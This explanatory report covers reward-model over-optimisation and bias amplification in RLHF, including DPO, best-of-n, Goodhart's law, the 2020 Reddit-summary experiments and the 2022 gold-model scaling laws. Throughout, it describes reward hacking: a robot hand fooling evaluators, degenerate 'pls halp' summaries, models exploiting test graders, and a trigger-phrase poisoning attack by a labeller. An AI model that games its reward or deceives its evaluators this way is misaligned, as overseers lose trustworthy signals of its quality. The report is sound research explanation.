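# Reward-model over-optimisation and the amplification of bias in training on human approval

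## How a language model is trained on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people like. A raw language model has learned only to continue text from the internet. It absorbs much knowledge that way but does not reliably do what a user asks. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will pick, and further training shifts the model towards answers that the second network predicts people will approve of. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the method's present form, and describe RLHF as the main strategy companies were using in 2023 to finish their models before release.

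Training a model to increase predicted approval can go wrong in two ways. Over-optimisation occurs when the prediction contains errors. Hard training can lead the model to produce answers that the prediction wrongly rates highly, so predicted approval keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Bias amplification can occur even when the prediction is accurate. If people slightly prefer one kind of answer, training can make the model give that kind almost every time.

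### From demonstrations to a score

Suppose a language model can answer the prompt "Please suggest a drink" only with "Tea" or "Coffee". For this prompt, the model is then a pair of probabilities, say 20 per cent for tea and 80 per cent for coffee. Real models spread their probability over vastly more answers, but the principle is the same. Such a distribution over answers is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward.

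Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a range of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an early and influential set of OpenAI models. The fine-tuned model usually then serves as the *reference policy*, a fixed model that later training should not move too far from. In the example used here, it answers "Coffee" 80 per cent of the time. Imitation has limits, though. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that there is rarely a single correct response when it comes to tone or politeness, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

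The next step is therefore to collect comparisons. The model produces several answers to one prompt and a labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine answers at a time, and gathered rankings for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. Labellers agreed with each other only 72.6 per cent of the time, so it makes sense to model the probability that a labeller will prefer one answer to another.

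The usual tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 between two rewards gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 73 per cent, and 3 gives 95 per cent. So if 73 people in 100 choose tea over coffee, the reward of "Tea" is one point higher than that of "Coffee". Only the difference matters, because adding ten points to both rewards would leave the probability the same.

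A *reward model* is a network that produces these numbers. Developers commonly take the fine-tuned language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and train it to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. In symbols, they minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller chose and $y_l$ is the one the labeller rejected.

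Ouyang and colleagues tested how well such scores generalise to new people by training reward models on the choices of four fifths of their labellers and testing them on the rest. The models predicted 69.6 per cent of the held-out labellers' choices, against 72.4 per cent for labellers in the training set. That is close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another. The models still mispredicted about three choices in ten, and the accuracy figure does not separate errors due to human disagreement from those due to defects in the models.

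Accuracy figures also cannot measure the gap between what is good and what people rate as good, because the labels record only approval. Casper and colleagues point out that a model can exploit this gap. The gap is why we distinguish the *proxy reward*, the score that training raises, from the *true reward*, the quality that score stands in for.

### The objective and its exact solution

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy $\pi$ to earn a high score without moving too far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

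$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy gives. The second is a penalty on the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take each answer, form the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average these logarithms over the answers of the new policy. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of each nat, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. (Notation varies: Liu and colleagues write $\tau$ for this weight, and some papers use $\beta$ for its inverse.)

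According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Without it, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues added their penalty specifically to reduce over-optimisation.

This objective has an exact solution:

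$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\cdot\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Each answer's old probability is its starting weight. The exponential multiplies that weight by a factor that grows very fast with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the weights so that the probabilities sum to one. With two answers, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by $e$ to the power of the reward difference over $\beta$. "Tea" starts at odds of one to four and its reward is one point higher, which gives the following.

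| β | Factor on the odds of "Tea" | New probability of "Tea" | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 29% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.98% | 1.61 |

At $\beta=1$ the policy still favours coffee, because the reference policy's preference for it outweighs the reward. At $\beta=0.1$ that preference hardly matters. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its score, but a rare answer can gain nearly all the probability if its score is far enough above the others. Errors in the reward pass through the same exponential, so if the reward model overrates an answer by one point at $\beta=0.1$, that answer's odds are 22,026 times too high.

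### Three ways of optimising

Nobody can apply the exact solution directly to a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Developers approximate it or work around it.

The classic algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty and raises the probability of answers that did better than expected. It also limits how much the policy may change in one step. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model scored the answers in place of the labellers. This makes the method affordable, but it also means that nobody checks the answers as the policy changes. Labellers preferred the answers of their InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters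 to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Best-of-$n$ leaves the policy alone. The system draws $n$ answers, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Five draws from the policy in the example contain at least one "Tea" with probability $1-0.8^5$, or 67 per cent, so a policy that says "Tea" one time in five becomes a system that says it two times in three. For a realistic policy, where ties in score are rare, the divergence has a neat formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use in place of an estimate:

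$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of four draws produces a divergence of 0.64 nats from the original model, and choosing the best of a thousand produces about 5.9. The computation grows faster, because each answer the user sees requires generating $n$ answers. Gao and colleagues warn against using nats to compare best-of-$n$ with reinforcement learning, because a policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without changing the reward.

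Direct methods do without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues obtained by turning the exact solution around. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big]$$

The last term is the trouble, but it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. It cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains only the policy and the reference policy:

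$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

With direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers fit the policy directly to the recorded comparisons, much as they would fit a reward model, without sampling new answers during training. A reward is still implicit in the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Because DPO derives from the same penalised objective, dropping the reward model is not in itself a reason to expect over-optimisation or the amplification of bias to disappear. Liu and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, since an explicit reward model can have the advantage when data are scarce or the assumptions about preferences are wrong, while DPO is most attractive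 when the policy network is flexible enough to represent the preferences itself.

### Goodhart's law

The worry about proxies is older than language models. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that cause this, which often occur together.

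*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest and cannot be avoided. Whoever selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. If a reward model's scores equal true quality plus random error, the top-scoring answer out of a hundred is probably good and probably lucky as well, perhaps because it contains a phrase that a few labellers happened to like. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, has the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Gao and colleagues put a number on the loss. When quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, each extra point of score brings on average

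$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

points of quality. With an error variance one third that of quality, three quarters of every gain is real. This fraction is always above zero, so under these assumptions quality lags behind the score and never falls. An actual decline needs another explanation.

The best candidate is *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with length. Suppose that the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons. The reward model then gives higher scores to longer answers without limit, and the policy produces answers longer than any the labellers saw, where extra words add nothing. They report that other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up produced very long answers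 where short ones would have been preferable. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes suddenly.

*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone acts on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long because information takes up space, but padding an uninformative answer does not make it informative. The result looks like that of extremal Goodhart, but padding also fails at ordinary lengths.

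In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with its own goals causes the collapse. A labeller paid by a tea merchant could vote for tea in every comparison. Casper and colleagues discuss a subtler version, in which a malicious labeller rewards harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears, though they consider the feasibility of such attacks unclear. The policy itself could also be the adversary, if it were capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, and cautioned that the trends they measured might break down for models that could.

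Optimising a proxy harder can stop helping or cause harm, depending on how the proxy's errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the first case weak and the second strong, and prove that the tails of the error distribution determine which occurs. Long tails are dangerous because, roughly, enormous errors, though still rare, are then frequent enough to account for most of the very highest scores. This is a concern for reward models because average accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to errors in the tails.

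### A wrong proxy and an exaggerated preference

Adding a third answer to the example shows over-optimisation. Suppose the model can also reply with a twelve-paragraph essay on the history of tea, with a probability of one in ten thousand (taken from the share of "Coffee"). No labeller has seen such a reply. Because longer answers tended to win in the training comparisons, the reward model gives the essay 3 points, against 1 for "Tea" and 0 for "Coffee". People would find the essay tiresome, and its true reward is −1, while the other two scores are correct. Under the reference policy, the average proxy reward and the average true reward are both 0.20. At $\beta=0.5$, the exact solution puts 64 per cent on "Tea" and under 2 per cent on the essay, which raises the average proxy reward to 0.69 and the average true reward to 0.62. At $\beta=0.1$, practically every reply is the essay, so the average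 proxy reward is 3.0 and the average true reward is −1.0. Optimisation first raised the true reward and then lowered it, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues measured with real networks.

Suppose we remove the essay and make the reward model perfect, so that training has no error to exploit. If 73 in 100 people prefer tea and the reward reflects this exactly, the policy at $\beta=0.1$ still answers "Tea" 99.98 per cent of the time. The exponential in the exact solution is the only reason the policy shows the preference far more strongly than people do. A better reward model would fix the essay problem but not this one. A larger $\beta$ weakens both, but also gives up some genuine improvement.

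Developers sometimes want this kind of exaggeration. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a good model should know about but certainly not assert in half of its answers. Even for drinks, a policy that always suggests tea pleases more people than one that copies the split in preferences. Exaggeration is a problem where the lean itself is undesirable or where variety has a value that no single comparison captures. Casper and colleagues raise the first concern about labellers, whose backgrounds may introduce biases that models then amplify. Over-optimisation and amplification also show up differently in tests. Over-optimised answers lose when people compare them with earlier ones, whereas amplified answers may keep winning individual comparisons, so the change is visible only across many answers.

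Reward-model over-optimisation and the amplification of bias both differ from overfitting, in which a network memorises peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all comparisons together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Grouping the comparisons from each prompt prevented this. At the fine-tuning stage, the policy overfitted by the standard measure after one pass through the demonstrations, yet further passes improved both its reward scores and its human ratings.

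In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. He says an over-optimised policy does get better at the proxy, even on fresh prompts, but the proxy measures the wrong thing. That seems right for the policy. The distinction is less clear for the reward model, because its misjudgement of the twelve paragraphs is a failure to generalise from the answers it was fitted on. Gao and colleagues also treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. Bias amplification is less like overfitting, because it would occur even with unlimited data.

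### Learned rewards in 2025 and 2026

Besides rewards that imitate human judges, developers now use two other kinds. For mathematics and programming, they often use verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final result or runs the code against tests. Liu and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a prominent example. The other kind uses AI judges, which are capable language models that compare answers in place of paid labellers and cost far less. Liu and colleagues regard verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, since no program can check whether an answer is helpful or has the right tone. They also note that many systems with AI judges keep some human supervision as an anchor. Learning from preferences also remains a standard stage in openly documented training recipes. Lambert cites Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models from 2025,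 among those that DPO improved across a broad range of skills.

The newer rewards are also proxies. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that an AI judge passes on its own blind spots. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Lambert reports models that exploit the test programs and graders meant to check them. So over-optimisation has spread beyond RLHF. Bias amplification is still most common where several answers are acceptable and the choice between them is a matter of taste. Developers also still depend on human approval for these tasks.

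## Summaries of Reddit posts: the first measurement with human judges (2020)

Researchers saw learned rewards go wrong before anyone measured how the problem worsens with optimisation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained small networks to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and a reward model learned from their choices. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

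OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on the same project, describes a different failure. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object fooled the evaluators by putting its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The team then added thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge. The Pong failure occurred because the reward model was wrong about what people wanted, but here the evaluators misjudged what they saw, so even a perfect predictor of their approval would have rewarded the trick.

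Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language models. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 60,000 human comparisons to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The resulting models, which they call "smart copiers", mostly copied whole sentences from the text and skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the first three sentences of the text. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the models copied because the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and because some labellers seem to have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. They also warn against evaluating a model with the same pool of labellers whose comparisons trained it, since a good result shows only that the model fits those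 people's ratings.

### Better labels and larger models

A year later, an overlapping team at OpenAI tried again, with more care over the labels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with a summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). After filtering, the dataset had 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Labellers judged the models' summaries against the poster's own TL;DR, called the *reference summary*.

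The researchers trained their labellers, answered questions in a chat room, and dismissed the weakest performers. On a shared set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent. So the labels were about as good as the researchers' own judgement. Ziegler and colleagues could not say the same of their labels. The finished dataset had 64,832 comparisons.

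The models belonged to the GPT-3 family and had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters, which is small by later standards. The team fine-tuned them only for summaries, not for chat, using supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and then PPO, with a KL penalty at β = 0.05 and a million generated summaries per run. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times its size that had only supervised training. The larger policy still won about 65 per cent of its comparisons after a correction for the greater length of its summaries. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the overall pattern with openly available models, and again found that the gains grew with model size.

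### Optimising to different degrees

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before the reward model stopped being informative. They trained a range of policies against an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, using different values of β, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. The share of comparisons that a policy wins directly measures how much people like its summaries.

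The reward model's scores also give a prediction of that share. Because the team had shifted the scores so that reference summaries averaged zero, the Bradley-Terry formula converts a summary's score into a predicted chance of beating a typical reference summary. Plotting the predictions and the labellers' actual choices against KL divergence shows where they differ.

Under light optimisation, both the reward model's score and the labellers' preference rose. As β shrank further, the policies' scores kept rising, but the labellers' preference for their summaries fell behind the reward model's prediction and then declined. By the end, the reward model was anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences, so higher scores went with worse summaries.

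Three policies that the team trained against this reward model moved 3.8 nats from the supervised model at β = 0.10, 9.4 nats at β = 0.07 and 19.0 nats at β = 0.05, so halving β multiplied the distance by five. The policy that the paper uses to illustrate over-optimisation moved 250 nats. For a summary of about 50 tokens, that is five nats per token, which means that the tokens the policy chose were, on geometric average, nearly 150 times more likely than under the supervised model. The successful 1.3-billion-parameter policy, which the team trained against a later reward model, moved 18 nats.

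The training data makes the collapse less surprising. The counts in the paper's appendix add up to about 47,000 comparisons for the earlier reward model. Only about 2,600 of these included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy had moved just 1.8 nats. The most heavily optimised summaries in the data were the best of 63 draws, at 3.2 nats. At 250 nats the reward model was scoring text unlike anything in its training data. This fits extremal Goodhart better than regressional Goodhart, which would normally only have slowed the improvement.

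The final reward model had a better chance of withstanding optimisation because, of the roughly 17,600 comparisons that the team added for it, about 12,000 included summaries from policies trained against the earlier reward model. Labellers could therefore mark down summaries that exploited the earlier model's errors. Christiano and colleagues had likewise concluded from Pong that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy changes. But Stiennon and colleagues did not repeat the test at different values of β with the final reward model, so it is unclear how much further one could have optimised against it.

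The test measures only the gap between the reward model and the labellers, which is narrower than the phrase "true reward" might suggest. If the labellers had a blind spot, as the robot's evaluators did, neither line would have shown it. The high agreement between labellers and researchers makes a gross error of this kind less likely, but the researchers could have shared the blind spot.

### Summaries at 250 nats

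The paper prints eight summaries from the over-optimised policy beside the reference summaries. In one post, a 28-year-old man says he wants to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The rest contains a complaint about harm to his fitness "both personally and academically thoght wise", an insult aimed at his own "policy", and a final "pls".

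The other seven follow nearly the same template, whether the post is about a broken fridge, a roommate who pockets a friend's rent or a girlfriend who still talks to her ex. They usually describe someone doing something "stubbornly". All eight contain a triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting", the word "dumbass" and a plea with "pls", often "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues describe the summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but note that they still convey the rough gist of the post. Some details seem inaccurate, though. One reference summary describes a girlfriend who is secretive on social networks, while the policy's version has her "obsessively snooping".

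This is bad writing, and the policy did not get its misspelt insults from the labellers. Most likely, each piece of the template scored a little higher than the alternatives, and training with a very weak penalty collected all the pieces. The researchers' other tests of their reward models offer a clue about one piece, "pls halp". They took reference summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model gave the version with the added question the higher score about two thirds of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter one did so only a quarter of the time. Since most posts in the dataset do come from people seeking advice, a closing request for help would usually have been a sign of a faithful summary. The paper does not connect this result with "pls halp", but the added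 question clearly resembles it.

The reward models also favoured longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 89 per cent of the time, about as often as human judges preferred it. When they improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 66 per cent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76 per cent of the time.

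The reward model had these faults even though its average accuracy was good. In 97 per cent of cases, it could tell a correct summary from one that swapped the roles of the people in the story. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out data by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8. A developer cannot use either figure to predict how far the policy can move from its starting point before it starts writing "pls halp".

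### Optimising word overlap

Before learned rewards, summarisation researchers commonly used ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. It is a cruder proxy than a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues compared the two in several ways, including how often each measure matched a labeller's choice of the better of two summaries from the same policy.

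| Measure | Agreement on summaries from the 6.7B supervised model | Agreement on summaries from the 6.7B policy trained on feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 71% | 60% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70% | 62% |
| 1.3B reward model | 68% | 57% |
| Length alone | 57% | 56% |
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |

On summaries from the policy trained on feedback, ROUGE was no better than chance at predicting which one labellers preferred, and choosing the longer summary would have worked better. The reward models also lost accuracy, but not all of that loss should be attributed to over-optimisation, because labellers agreed less with one another on these summaries too (with a wide margin of error, about six points either way). The remaining differences between the summaries were presumably smaller or more a matter of taste.

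The team then optimised each measure directly with best-of-*n*. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and had labellers judge the ones each measure scored highest. Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, so ROUGE and a reward model can be compared even though their scales differ. At 2,048 samples the divergence is only 6.6 nats, far below the 250 that produced the strange summaries.

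The quality of summaries selected by ROUGE peaked after less optimisation, and at a substantially lower rate of human preference, than with any of the three reward models that the team tested. All three had learned from human comparisons, and one was an earlier reward model fitted to about three quarters of the data. Optimisation can therefore spoil a measure like ROUGE, which is neither a neural network nor based on human ratings.

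In the same paper, labellers found summaries from best-of-*n* and PPO about equally good when the two methods reached the same average reward, although the PPO policy had moved further from the supervised model. This supports the later warning by Gao and colleagues against comparing the two methods by their distance in nats.

### The cost of a human curve

A single curve for a single reward model could not show whether the peak moves when the reward model is larger, or how much extra data would postpone the decline. Human labellers would have had to make a great many judgements to answer these questions, because they have to assess new summaries from every policy.

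If a policy wins about half its comparisons, 600 judgements measure its win rate with a standard error of two percentage points. Reducing the error to one point takes 2,400. Measuring ten policies for each of ten reward models that precisely would take 240,000 judgements, nearly four times as many as in the whole dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, which took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy also took about 320 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor).

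Human feedback had been much cheaper for games. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds to compare two clips, and the team estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or 36 dollars at the American minimum wage. Comparing summaries is slower. A labeller in the 2020 project first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, then read the post of up to 512 tokens, and then chose between the summaries.

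In some experiments, Christiano and colleagues had also replaced the human judges with a program that looked up which clip had earned more points in the game. Reddit summaries have no such score, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth. This let them judge as many answers as their computers could process, enough to fit formulas to the rise and fall of those scores.

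## A synthetic judge: measuring when the true score peaks and falls (2022)

To replace the human labellers, Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on people's choices for InstructGPT. They call it the *gold* reward model. In their experiments, its score is the only measure of an answer's quality. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the gold model, optimised policies against these imitations, and used the gold model to score the resulting policies' answers.

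### A reward model in place of the labellers

The policies were GPT-3-family models, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, that the team had fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, the gold model scored both answers, and the team recorded the higher-scoring one as preferred. The team kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained the proxy reward models on the other 90,000.

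These labels are cleaner than human ones because the gold model scores consistently and the higher-scoring answer is always labelled the winner, however small the margin. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, so that either answer could win when the scores were close, but this gave noisier results.

The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so the largest was half the size of the gold model. The team left out two smaller proxies that did barely better than chance. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers who use this set-up usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully.

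The team then optimised policies against each proxy with PPO or best-of-*n* and scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

The gold model is itself only a model, and it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. One of the paper's sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers. That answer is correct, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among a hundred answers, the proxy's top-scoring answer was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes that damage passing vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55, higher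 than the sponge's. Gold scores can be this erratic for a single prompt, but the curves that follow are smooth because they are averages over many prompts.

Since the gold model and the proxies have the same architecture, they may well share some faults, and the experiment cannot detect over-optimisation that exploits a shared fault. In the version they published in 2023, Gao and colleagues added a warning that their method gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. The experiment also does not cover errors in human judgement, such as those of the evaluators who were fooled by the robot hand.

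### Measuring the distance

The horizontal axis of the team's graphs is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one:

$$d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

The square root makes $d$ behave more like an ordinary distance. If a bell curve is shifted sideways by $s$ standard deviations, the KL divergence between the old and new curves is $s^2/2$, so doubling the shift quadruples the divergence but doubles $d$. In the reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

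For best-of-*n*, the team calculated the divergence from the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Its derivation is short. Give every possible answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score no higher. A single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The best of $n$ draws has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which happens with probability $u^n$. Differentiating this gives $n u^{n-1}$, the factor by which best-of-*n* raises the probability of an answer at rank $u$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers that best-of-*n* returns:

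$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ when $u$ is the highest of $n$ random ranks.

The derivation assumes that the same answer practically never comes up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general the formula gives only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. However many times we draw, the divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when the model always gives the better answer. The formula, however, grows without limit as the number of draws increases. For the model that answers "Tea" one time in five, best-of-5 has a true divergence of 0.52 nats, while the formula gives 0.81. The formula is accurate when each answer is very improbable, as is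 the case for most long replies. With tens of thousands of draws for a prompt that has a short, obvious answer, it could noticeably overstate the divergence.

Finding the average gold score for each $n$ would be expensive if every measurement needed fresh samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an explanatory post on best-of-*n*, describes the shortcut that the team used. Draw one large set of $N$ answers, sort them by proxy score, and consider every possible subset of $n$ answers. The answer in position $i$ from the bottom wins a subset when the other $n-1$ answers all come from the $i-1$ below it, so its share of the wins is

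$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

With four answers and $n=2$, there are six pairs. The lowest-ranked answer wins none of them, and the others win one, two and three. Weighting the four gold scores by 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 gives an estimate for best-of-2, and the same four answers can be reused for best-of-3.

### Two laws for the rise and fall

As optimisation increased, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fitted the average curves well:

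$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

(The paper calls the coefficients α and β. This report uses $a$ and $b$ because β already stands for the weight of the KL penalty.) The values of $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $a$ determines how quickly the answers improve at first, and $b$ how strongly over-optimisation counteracts the improvement.

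To find the peak of the best-of-*n* curve, set its slope, $a-2bd$, to zero. This gives

$$d_{\text{peak}}=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad R_{\text{peak}}=\frac{a^2}{4b}$$

(A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but that is where the maximum lies, not how high it is.) The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is $a-b\log d-b$, so its peak lies at

$$d_{\text{peak}}=e^{\,a/b-1},\qquad R_{\text{peak}}=b\,e^{\,a/b-1}$$

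With the invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the best-of-*n* law peaks at $d=2.5$. This corresponds to $d^2=6.25$ nats, which takes about 1,400 draws by the formula above.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

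The first ten draws give nearly three quarters of the possible improvement. After the peak, the true score falls very slowly as computation increases, because doubling the number of draws adds only about 0.7 nats. With these coefficients, anyone using best-of-*n* would run out of money long before the answers became worse than the original model's.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $a=1$ and $b=0.4$ in the reinforcement learning law. The gold score then reaches its peak of 1.79 at about 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148 nats. In general, a best-of-*n* curve returns to zero at four times the divergence of its peak, and a reinforcement learning curve at about 7.4 times.

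The team chose the best-of-*n* law using data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats, and the law predicted the new gold scores well. This is evidence for the law because the team chose it before seeing the new data. But sixty times as many draws increases $d$ only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the experiment extends the tested range less than the number of draws suggests.

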